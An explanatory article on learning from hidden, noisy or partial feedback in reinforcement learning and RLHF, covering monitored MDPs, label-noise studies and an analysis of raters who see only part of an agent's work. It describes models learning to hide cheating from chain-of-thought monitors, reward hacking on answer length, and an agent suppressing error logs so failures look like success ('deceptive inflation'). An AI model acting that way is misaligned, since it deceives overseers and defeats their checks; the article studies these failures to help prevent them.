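Parisi and colleagues compared the algorithm with five others in small grid worlds, with 100 runs each. The large coin gave a reward of 1 and the small ones 0.1. In some versions, the agent had to ask for each reward, press a button, find an available expert or complete a sequence of actions to make rewards visible, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Their algorithm was the only one to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment. Optimism worked best when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, but it failed even when the monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at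 random.

Trying everything equally often is wasteful if only some rewards are hard to see. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns how the monitor works and uses that knowledge to plan. In most episodes, it aims for a high reward, with an optimistic bonus for whatever it has rarely tried. In a smaller number of "observe" episodes, it aims only to see rewards it hasn't seen before. If the agent has tried an action many times without seeing its reward, the incentive to try again shrinks.

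The new algorithm beat the 2024 one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other five. It also succeeded when the button made rewards visible only 5% of the time. When the researchers told the agent in advance how that monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. Their theoretical limit on the number of poor decisions is inversely proportional to the chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times higher at 5% than at 100%.

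### Rewards that nobody will ever see

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. If a supervisor never works evenings, the agent can't find out what its evening work is worth, and no algorithm can guarantee the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues instead look for a *minimax-optimal* policy, one that does best under the worst set of rewards that fits what the agent could observe. In practice, the agent assumes that each reward it can never see has the lowest possible value.

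Suppose one path leads to gold bars worth 0.1, and another leads to either a treasure chest worth 1 or a snake worth −10, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, which earns 0.9 less than the other path if the chest is there and 10.1 more if the snake is. Minimax ignores how likely each outcome is, so the agent would still take the gold if the chest were 99% likely, even though the hidden path would then be worth 0.89 on average.

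In the researchers' test of this rule, the new algorithm learned to avoid the cells with permanently hidden rewards, while the 2024 algorithm kept visiting them. The older algorithm had started with random guesses for those rewards and never received anything to correct them. But the hidden cells in this test really did pay −10, the worst possible reward, so pessimism was bound to look good. (Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older algorithm would eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses were pessimistic.)

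### Filling in the gaps with a reward model

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot shows that pessimism isn't always necessary. In one version of the task, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot can't rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. But its reward model, a neural network, treated plants on the right like those on the left. The robot watered both and earned about the same in each half.

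The researchers then put cacti in the right half and deducted 1 point each time the robot watered one. The robot had never seen a reward for watering a cactus, and it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. Its observations distinguished cacti from other plants, but the reward model could not have learned from the left half that the difference mattered.

RLHF fills in missing judgements in the same way. Kazemipour and colleagues say that RLHF doesn't capture their problem, because its rewards are either always observable or never observable. The policy indeed never receives a ⊥ during training, because the reward model scores every output. But if no rater has judged an output, its score is a prediction, like the robot's estimate for the right half of the room.

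The accuracy of those predictions depends on how the unrated outputs differ from the rated ones. If developers randomly choose which outputs to rate, the unrated ones will be similar on average, and a good reward model should predict their ratings about as well as it predicts new ratings. The predictions can be wrong when the two groups differ in a way that affects quality. Suppose raters see many recipes but no questions about medicine. They prefer answers that give an exact quantity to answers that begin with "it depends", and the reward model learns this preference. It may then give a high score to an exact drug dose when the right answer depends on the patient's weight and kidney function. More recipe ratings would only strengthen the preference.

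Training can also create this difference, as the policy moves towards answers unlike those raters judged. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this, but it applies equally to changes that the reward model can score accurately. Developers can check for the problem by having raters judge a random sample of the latest answers and comparing their choices with the reward model's predictions.

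Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried a more selective form of caution. They trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards, each from a different random starting point. Where the models disagree about an action, the data isn't enough to determine its value. To train one cautious policy, they repeatedly drew 10 of these models and optimized the policy's average reward under the 5 that scored it lowest. For another, they used only the single lowest score.

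This time the robot could see rewards for both ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, and the other half also contained new kinds of plants. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind an average of 4.01 times per episode, almost as often as ordinary plants in that half (4.13), though the figure varied a lot between runs. The cautious policies watered that new kind about 80% less often and ordinary plants 16–17% more often. They would have been just as reluctant to water a new plant that badly needed it. Disagreement is also an imperfect warning sign for RLHF, because reward models trained on the same recipes may all agree about the drug dose.

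### Why developers keep signals out of training

Cost is one reason to withhold feedback. A rating is worth buying only if it could change what the model does enough to justify paying for the rater's time.

Developers also hold some signals back to use as an independent check. If Christiano and colleagues had trained their agent on the Atari score instead of hiding it, a good result wouldn't have shown that human comparisons were enough to teach the game.

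A test score that developers keep back for checking is different from the hidden rewards described above. The plant-watering robot is supposed to work out what its hidden rewards would be and act on them. The test score has no part in the training objective, and it is useful for checking because training hasn't pushed the model towards it.

The same argument applies to a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Developers can have a monitor, either a person or another model, read this reasoning for signs of cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 cases. If training then penalises every case the monitor catches, the number caught might fall to 5. Developers couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model had nearly stopped cheating or still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Training against a monitor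 can teach a model to avoid detection while it continues to cheat.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under one guideline, automated graders (programs or models that score outputs during training) shouldn't have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitoring of their chain of thought. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

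Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders accidentally had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Even when graders can't see the reasoning, training on the answer can change it, because the same weights produce both. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment.

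### Telling the model how it is evaluated

*Evaluation-conditioned training* instead gives the model more information about its feedback. Each training prompt has a label describing how the evaluator will judge the answer, including the evaluator's weaknesses. The hope is that the model will link bad habits to the weak evaluators that rewarded them. When using the trained model, developers would add a label describing a better evaluator than any they had.

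Its developers tried this on a small language model that had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. During training, the simulated evaluator gave some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the test, the label indicated that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a case the model had never encountered. The model agreed with wrong answers less often than models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. But the technique worked only after much adjustment, and it is much easier to define a correct sum than good advice.

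The approach depends on the model treating the label as a true description of the standard it should meet. If the model learns only how to respond to the particular labels used in training, describing a perfect evaluator might have little effect. Accurate labels also teach the model which bad answers each weak evaluator rewards, and the model could give those answers after training whenever a prompt suggests that the evaluator is weak.

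Developers could combine this approach with OpenAI's guideline by describing the graders in the labels while keeping the chain-of-thought monitor out of both the labels and the score.

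## How much error in the feedback can training tolerate?

A reward model fills in missing ratings by generalising from the ratings people did give, and some of those are wrong. A rater may mean to pick A but click B, or pick an answer they would have rejected on a second reading. *Feedback noise* is the difference between the judgements raters report and the judgements they would give after careful thought with full information.

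The harm depends on the pattern of the errors. Slips of the mouse happen on every sort of pair and in both directions, so they largely cancel out over many ratings. Guesses are concentrated on pairs that are hard to judge. If raters overrate long answers, their errors all push the same way, and more ratings only make the learner surer of the wrong thing. (Deliberate misreporting can follow any of these patterns, and a rater who can't see part of the model's work makes errors that no amount of care would prevent.)

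### Random flips

Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B with probability P, and slips flip a share e of the labels at random. A label for A can then come about in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and didn't slip, or the rater preferred B and did:

observed rate for A = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. Flips multiply any lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, so A's lead falls from 0.4 to 0.24. The better answer stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the learner gets the order backwards.

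| Labels flipped | Observed rate when P = 0.9 | Learned reward gap | Ratings needed for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4× |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |

Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, so a lead half as large takes four times as many ratings to detect. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², which gives the last column. For example, if careful raters prefer A 55% of the time, about 400 ratings put that lead two standard errors above an even split. With 25% of labels flipped it takes about 1,600, and with 40% about 10,000.

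Extra ratings establish the order of the answers, but they don't restore the size of the gaps between their rewards. At 20% noise, a gap of 2.2 shrinks to 1.05 and one of 4.6 to 1.35, and no gap can exceed 1.39. The reward model then hardly distinguishes a somewhat worse answer from a terrible one. Small gaps shrink by about the same factor, which has much the same effect on the policy as raising β, so a developer could compensate by lowering β. Large gaps shrink by a larger factor, so no single value of β can compensate for both.

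### How noisy are real ratings?

One way to estimate noise is to count the labels to which a trained model gives a low probability. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a program called Cleanlab. It flagged 38.97% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, a set of preferences drawn from Reddit. It flagged far fewer in three other datasets: 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 3.58% in HelpSteer and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

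The HH-RLHF figure probably reflects the study's set-up more than careless rating. Pan and colleagues study scores for single answers, and their 321,600 samples are twice the roughly 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training set. They appear to have split each comparison into one "good" answer and one "bad" one. But the rejected answer may be good, only not as good as the other, and a model given that answer alone has no information about how the two compared. SHP's preference labels also compare two answers, whereas the three datasets with low figures grade answers individually. The 38.97% is therefore a poor estimate of e for the original comparisons.

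A more direct method is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If every rating had an independent chance e of being wrong, the two ratings would agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 68% agreement would imply an e of 20%.

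People repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better", against 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 46 and 29 cases, chance could explain it. The form also had an "about the same" option, so some of the 32% who didn't repeat their choice may have moved to a tie instead of reversing their preference. Like the repeated pairs used to check paid raters, the test can't detect a mistake that a person makes both times. The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" comparisons to train and test their reward model, which makes the data more consistent but discards the close calls.

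When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The result doesn't establish whether the original or the new verdicts were right, because removing raters also changes whose opinions count.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal which ones are unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The participant was then shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

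This weakens the proposal of Buyl and colleagues that datasets should record raters' reasons, since people can write a fluent reason for a choice they never made. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because a dataset would record the original choice, which may have been sound. The page also showed only one of the two answers, so participants had to remember the text to notice the swap.

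### Disagreement without error

Wu's participants agreed with HH-RLHF's recorded labels on only 56.1% of comparisons, but not all of the other 43.9% should be counted as errors. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the reasons for disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories under four headings, of which only the last is noise: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. If a user asks for a poem about autumn, for example, one rater may want a haiku and another a ballad, and neither would change their mind on reflection.

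These cases look the same in pooled choices. Suppose 74% of labels favour A. Every rater might prefer A 90% of the time, with mistakes flipping 20% of the labels. Or 74% of raters might always prefer A and 26% always prefer B, with no mistakes. The reward model learns a reward gap of 1.05 either way. A developer should correct for the noise in the first case, but doing so in the second would exaggerate the majority's preference at the expense of the minority.

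Repeated judgements help to distinguish real differences between raters from noise. If raters differ but make no mistakes, each will match their own earlier choice every time, while two different raters will match 62% of the time. If the variation is all noise, both figures will be 62%. A developer who collects only one rating per pair can't make this comparison.

Even repeated judgements don't settle what raters meant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical enough to act on. Each rater can be consistent while answering a different question. Clearer instructions would help here, but removing raters wouldn't.

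Inconsistent feedback can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish *non-attitudes*, where a person has no opinion but answers anyway, from *constructed preferences*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. The inconsistency becomes a problem when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first.

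### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels?

Nobody knows the true error rate in real data, so researchers add errors to a dataset and see what changes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, whose raters grade each comparison on seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with randomly chosen levels, then tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of comparisons with known winners.

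Randomising a label is milder than flipping it. Three of the seven levels favour the answer the rater preferred, three favour the other answer, and one is a tie, so a random draw reverses the rater's preference only three times in seven. The second column of the table applies this to labels that weren't originally ties.

| Labels randomised | Labels now on the wrong side | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
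|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the model trained on 75% random labels still learned a good deal. The flip formula predicts this, since correct labels still outnumber wrong ones. Accuracy fell more on harder questions. With half the labels random, it fell from 0.728 to 0.636 on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" questions, but only from 0.897 to 0.878 on its safety questions.

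Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one level up or down. Even when they shifted every label, RewardBench accuracy was 0.846. The name is misleading, because each label was equally likely to move in either direction. A one-level move also can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B, only into a tie. So the result shows that reward models tolerate imprecise grades, but not whether they tolerate raters who consistently lean one way. Accuracy under shift noise ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear trend, which suggests that a difference of three or four points between single training runs, including the drop at 25% random labels, may be partly chance.

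Noisy labels can also damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF and measured how often the reward model picked the right answer and the average gap between the scores of the two answers. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the reward model changed which answer it preferred in 11% of pairs. Changes from wrong to right had evidently offset most of the changes from right to wrong. The average gap halved at 16.3% flipped labels for DeBERTa, which has 86 million weights, and at 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. The formula puts the halving point at 25% for close pairs and earlier for clear ones, so the smaller model fits it and the larger one tolerated more noise than predicted.

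To see what this does to behaviour, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on uncorrupted labels then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the picks improved on a randomly chosen answer, and at 50% they didn't improve at all. But the corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. (The judge in this test was itself a reward model, so the experiment measures agreement with the clean model and not with people.)

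### Errors on hard pairs

Real raters make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones, and this can distort the gaps between answers more than uniform noise does. Suppose raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time but find the comparison confusing, so 40% of their labels flip. The observed rate is 58%. On an easier comparison, they would prefer C to D 70% of the time and only 5% of labels flip, for an observed rate of 68%. The learner concludes that the preference for C over D is stronger than the preference for A over B, when the opposite is true. Extra ratings of the same pairs won't correct this.

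Wu flipped 30% of HH-RLHF's labels in two ways. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the average gap largely intact and reversed 23% of DeBERTa's preferences. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps reduced the average gap to almost zero and reversed 40% of preferences, close to the 44% reversed by flipping half of all labels at random.

The result is surprising because a label on a close pair normally carries little information. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This is incomplete, because the standard loss produces an even larger update when the model confidently disagrees with a label, as it would with a mislabelled easy pair. The experiment shows that the same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage. But it reversed every label in the hard group, whereas raters who guess would get about half of them right,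 so it probably overstates the damage from ordinary guessing.

### Errors that all point the same way

Suppose a short answer deserves a reward 0.5 higher than a long one, but raters unconsciously add 0.8 for length. Their choices then imply that the long answer is better by 0.3. A thousand more ratings would make that estimate more precise but leave the order wrong. The policy learns to write longer answers, because length is easy to produce and the reward model scores it highly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this exploitation to reward models that rely on length, phrasing and style when ratings are noisy and biased. Its remedy is to limit how many features can contribute to a score.

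Random noise can strengthen the preference for longer answers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped. Labels flipped at that rate no longer favour any kind of answer, so the preference for length must have come from the model or the training process. Such biases affect the score more as the raters' labels become less informative.

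Consistent errors are also hard to find, because they don't clash with the rest of the data. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of answers rated by a language model. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, but people discovered it only by reading the data months after the dataset's release.

### When the answer key is wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of raters, but the stored answers that the program checks against can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had reported that these errors hardly matter, and that a model trained on entirely incorrect answers performed within 5% of one trained on correct answers.

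Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those "incorrect" answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had rejected a correct answer because its format was different. They used GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual checks to remove the unsuitable 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong. Training on these produced a model 9% less accurate on the MATH-500 test than training on clean data. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

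They found no safe level of noise. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8% when all of them were. Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Training on the originals gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe their reward model's decline as graceful, which makes these findings sound worse by comparison than the scores justify. With half the data corrupted, the reward model lost 8.6 points on RewardBench, while the mathematics models lost a little over 3% on MATH-500. The two scores also have different floors, because a reward model that has learned nothing gets about half its comparisons right, whereas the mathematics models could already solve many problems before this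 training began.

Wrong preference labels and wrong stored answers affect training differently, though. A wrong label usually appears alongside correct labels on similar answers, and the reward model averages over them before the policy receives any score. A stored answer determines the policy's score directly, so if it is wrong, a correct solution to that problem is marked wrong every time the model produces it.

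Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times, gets it right 12 times and makes the same mistake 4 times, but the answer stored as correct is that mistake. GRPO, the usual algorithm, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The 4 wrong attempts score +1.7 and the 12 correct ones −0.6, so training reinforces the mistake. This was likely to happen in Zhu and Kang's experiment because the wrong answers came from the same model they trained. The model received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the clean ones, which would look like success on a training chart.

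Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms with 50% wrong answers, and none did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO. Those that correct for errors assume the errors occur at random and at a known rate. In practice, the chance that an answer is wrong depends on the question, and the error rate is hard to estimate.

### Correcting for noise with a small clean set

If the error rate for each item were known, a developer could run the flip formula in reverse. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, try to estimate those rates from a small set of carefully checked labels. Their method is for single answers labelled good (1) or bad (0), such as those that users mark with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It allows the two kinds of mistake to have different rates. For an answer x, μ(x) is the chance that someone labels it bad although it is good, and ν(x) is the chance that someone labels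 it good although it is bad. Then

P(labelled good) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(really good) + ν

With both rates equal to e, this is the earlier formula. The method has two stages.

In the first, a small neural network estimates μ and ν for every answer. The program uses these values to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one, (label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). It then compares the results with the clean set by *optimal transport*, which matches one collection of points to another so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. Two answers count as more different if their texts differ in meaning or their labels disagree. The program adjusts the network to reduce the total difference, so that the converted labels come to resemble the clean labels on similar answers.

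In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy data with a corrected loss. For an answer labelled good, the loss is

[(1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for an answer labelled bad, the roles are reversed. With both rates at 0.2, a "good" label counts 1.33 times as evidence that the answer is good, and the loss for "bad" is subtracted 0.33 times. If the answer really is good, 80% of its labels will be right and 20% wrong, and the two corrected losses average out to exactly the loss that a clean label would have given.

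The correction removes the bias but can't recover the lost information. With both rates at 0.4, the weights become 3 and −2, so individual labels have large, opposing effects and the learner needs far more of them to reach a stable average.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average. SelectiveRM is the same group's earlier method, which needs no clean labels and ignores any label that conflicts with the labels on similar answers. TrainRef was the strongest competitor that used the clean labels.

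| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

With a single error rate for all answers, the method loses nearly half of its gain on HelpSteer and more than half on the other two datasets, which fits Zhu and Kang's experience with such corrections. The improvement also carried over to behaviour. When Pan and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with no correction. However, several other methods had a smaller average absolute error than CleanRM on each dataset.

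The method depends on demanding assumptions. The two error rates for an answer must add up to less than 1, because otherwise the labels would be useless or misleading. The clean set must contain answers similar to those in the noisy data. The corrected loss is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the estimated error rates are right. The researchers created the noise artificially, using a reward model's predictions to decide which labels were more likely to flip, and real mistakes may be less regular. They leave comparisons between two answers, the standard form of RLHF data, to future work.

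Other methods relax some of these requirements. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) adapts DPO to preference labels whose chance of being flipped depends on the pair being compared. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to labels on which raters agree. This works well when errors come from careless clicking, but it would also reduce the influence of a careful rater with unusual tastes.

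CleanRM has a version of the same problem, because it assumes that every answer has one true label. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two replies to a user, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They call the practical reply the true preference and treat choosing the reassuring one as an error. If some users do want reassurance, the method will train the model to ignore their preference, and whoever labels the clean set decides which users' preferences are ignored.

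## What does a model learn when raters see only part of its work?

Under *partial observation*, the rater sees only some of what the model did or caused, so even a careful rater can get a label wrong. Suppose an AI agent installs some software and a person rates its work by reading the log. If the agent ran a command that suppresses error messages, the log won't show a failure, and the rater can't find it however closely they read. Cleaning up labels assumes that a careful rater would have got them right, which isn't true in this case.

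Unlike misclicks, the raters' errors in this example depend on what the model does. A policy that keeps problems out of the log gets better ratings than one that reports them, so training can make raters' errors more common. Lang and colleagues analyse when this happens. They expect partial observation to become normal, because agents increasingly work in the background and checking everything they do takes a lot of time.

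### What the rater's choices teach

Let s be the full history of what happened, G(s) its true return, and o the record that the rater sees. Several histories may fit the same record, so the rater has a belief B(s | o), which gives each history a probability. To the rater, the record is worth the average return under that belief:

V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The rater then chooses between two records according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

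P(o preferred to o′) = σ(V(o) − V(o′))

Ordinary RLHF ignores the belief and treats the choice as a judgement of the histories themselves. Suppose each history always leaves the same record, O(s). Running the logistic function in reverse, as under full observation, then gives the differences between the values of V. The return that RLHF learns is therefore

G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

plus an arbitrary constant. Training maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, although the developer wanted to maximise J, the average of G. Two histories that leave the same record get the same learned return, however different they are. DPO has the same problem, because it fits the same choices.

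### The silent installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has installed the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and must decide what to do about CUDA, the software that lets other programs use the chip. It can stop, try installing CUDA with normal logging, or try installing it with error messages suppressed. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 more for a working CUDA. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt and, in their tests, 1 more for hiding the failure.

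If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater assigns probability h to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it having stopped after installing the drivers. The learned return for both histories is 1 − 6h. The table gives this return for two values of h.

| What happened | What the log says about CUDA | True return | Learned return, h = 50% | Learned return, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success | 11 | 11 | 11 |
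| Visible attempt failed | Error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Silenced attempt failed | Nothing | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

What training selects also depends on the chance that the installation works. Lang and colleagues tested a 50% chance with the more trusting rater and a 10% chance with the more suspicious one.

| Policy | True average, trusting case | Learned average, trusting case | True average, suspicious case | Learned average, suspicious case |
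|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try with normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try with errors suppressed | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |

In the trusting case, the best policy is to try with normal logging, but RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. Suppression makes failures look like −2 instead of −4, so the learned average rises by 1, even though the true average falls by 0.5. Training would select normal logging only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, because only then would an empty log look worse than an error message.

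In the suspicious case, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the rater takes the empty log left by stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF selects a visible attempt, which loses 3.5 on average compared with stopping. Making the rater less suspicious would only move the policy from visible attempts to silenced ones. A silenced attempt leaves either the same log as stopping or a log that shows success, so it looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion.

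In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions only failures. Compared with stopping, a successful installation is worth 5 more and a failed one 1 less. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but lowers the value by 1 because it fills the log with text that the rater doesn't want to read. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best choice is to install with the default log, which is worth 2 more than stopping on average.

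RLHF doesn't select it, however much the rater trusts an empty log. If the rater is 90% sure that an empty log means success, stopping appears to be worth 4.5, and the policy learns not to install NumPy at all. If the rater is only 10% sure, verbose logging looks best, at 1.5. Stopping looks better than verbose logging once the rater is more than 30% sure.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

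Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities:

- **Overestimation error:** E⁺(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s) if this is positive, and otherwise 0.
- **Underestimation error:** E⁻(s) = G(s) − G_obs(s) if this is positive, and otherwise 0.

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the rater's errors averaged over the histories the policy produces. In the trusting CUDA case, the rater overestimates the value of a silenced failure by 3 and half of the attempts fail, so the overestimation error is 1.5. In the suspicious case, the rater underestimates the value of stopping by 5.4.

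Lang and colleagues then define two failures relative to a reference policy, usually the best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower J. The CUDA policy that suppresses errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the needless visible attempt is an example of overjustification. They also give a human example of overjustification, in which a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

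Their central theorem is that a suboptimal policy selected by RLHF must show at least one of these failures. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Because J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, the selected policy must also have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

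The theorem assumes that each history always leaves the same record, that comparisons are unlimited and that training finds a policy with the highest J_obs. It also assumes that the best policy isn't among those with the highest J_obs. Finally, it assumes that raters choose according to the formula for V, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic, since real people are less consistent. The theorem gives no estimate of how often RLHF selects a bad policy.

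Both names suggest more than the definitions require. Deceptive inflation needs no intent, only a policy whose good ratings come with more overestimation. Overjustification doesn't even need the policy to justify anything. The policy that never installs NumPy counts as an example, because the rater no longer underestimates it, although it has given the rater no extra information. (It counts as deceptive inflation too.)

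### What stays unknown even if the rater's belief is known

The learner in these examples uses a wrong model of how the rater sees the world. Even if a developer knew the rater's belief exactly and built it into the learning algorithm, the rater's choices would still depend on the return only through V. Any change to the return that leaves every V the same therefore also leaves every choice the same.

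In the CUDA example, the returns can change without affecting the rater's choices. A log that reports success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both have a true return of 11. If the returns were instead 111 for a success with errors suppressed and −89 for one without, the average would still be 11, so the rater would make the same choices. A policy trained on those returns would always suppress errors.

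In symbols, let **B** be the operation that turns returns into values of records, so that V = **B**·G. Let **Γ** be the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of a history. A return function G̃ fits the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both the kernel of **B** and the image of **Γ**. Being in the kernel means that **B**·G′ = 0, so the rater's average doesn't change. Being in the image means that some assignment of rewards to states could produce G′. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, as it does under full observation.

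The NumPy example is unambiguous because the learner can work out one of the two histories that look alike, using visible failures and early stops to infer what stopping after Python is worth. A rater who is 90% sure that an empty log means success values that log at 4.5 more than stopping, and dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5, the true value of a quiet installation. In the CUDA example, no other record separates a silenced success from an open one.

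Lang and colleagues used the two CUDA cases and two NumPy cases above to test a learner that takes the rater's belief into account. It found the best policy in three of the four, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. It failed in the trusting CUDA case, where it still suppressed errors, because the feedback was compatible with more than one return function and didn't determine which was right. The suspicious CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. The NumPy cases, where it also succeeded, had no such ambiguity.

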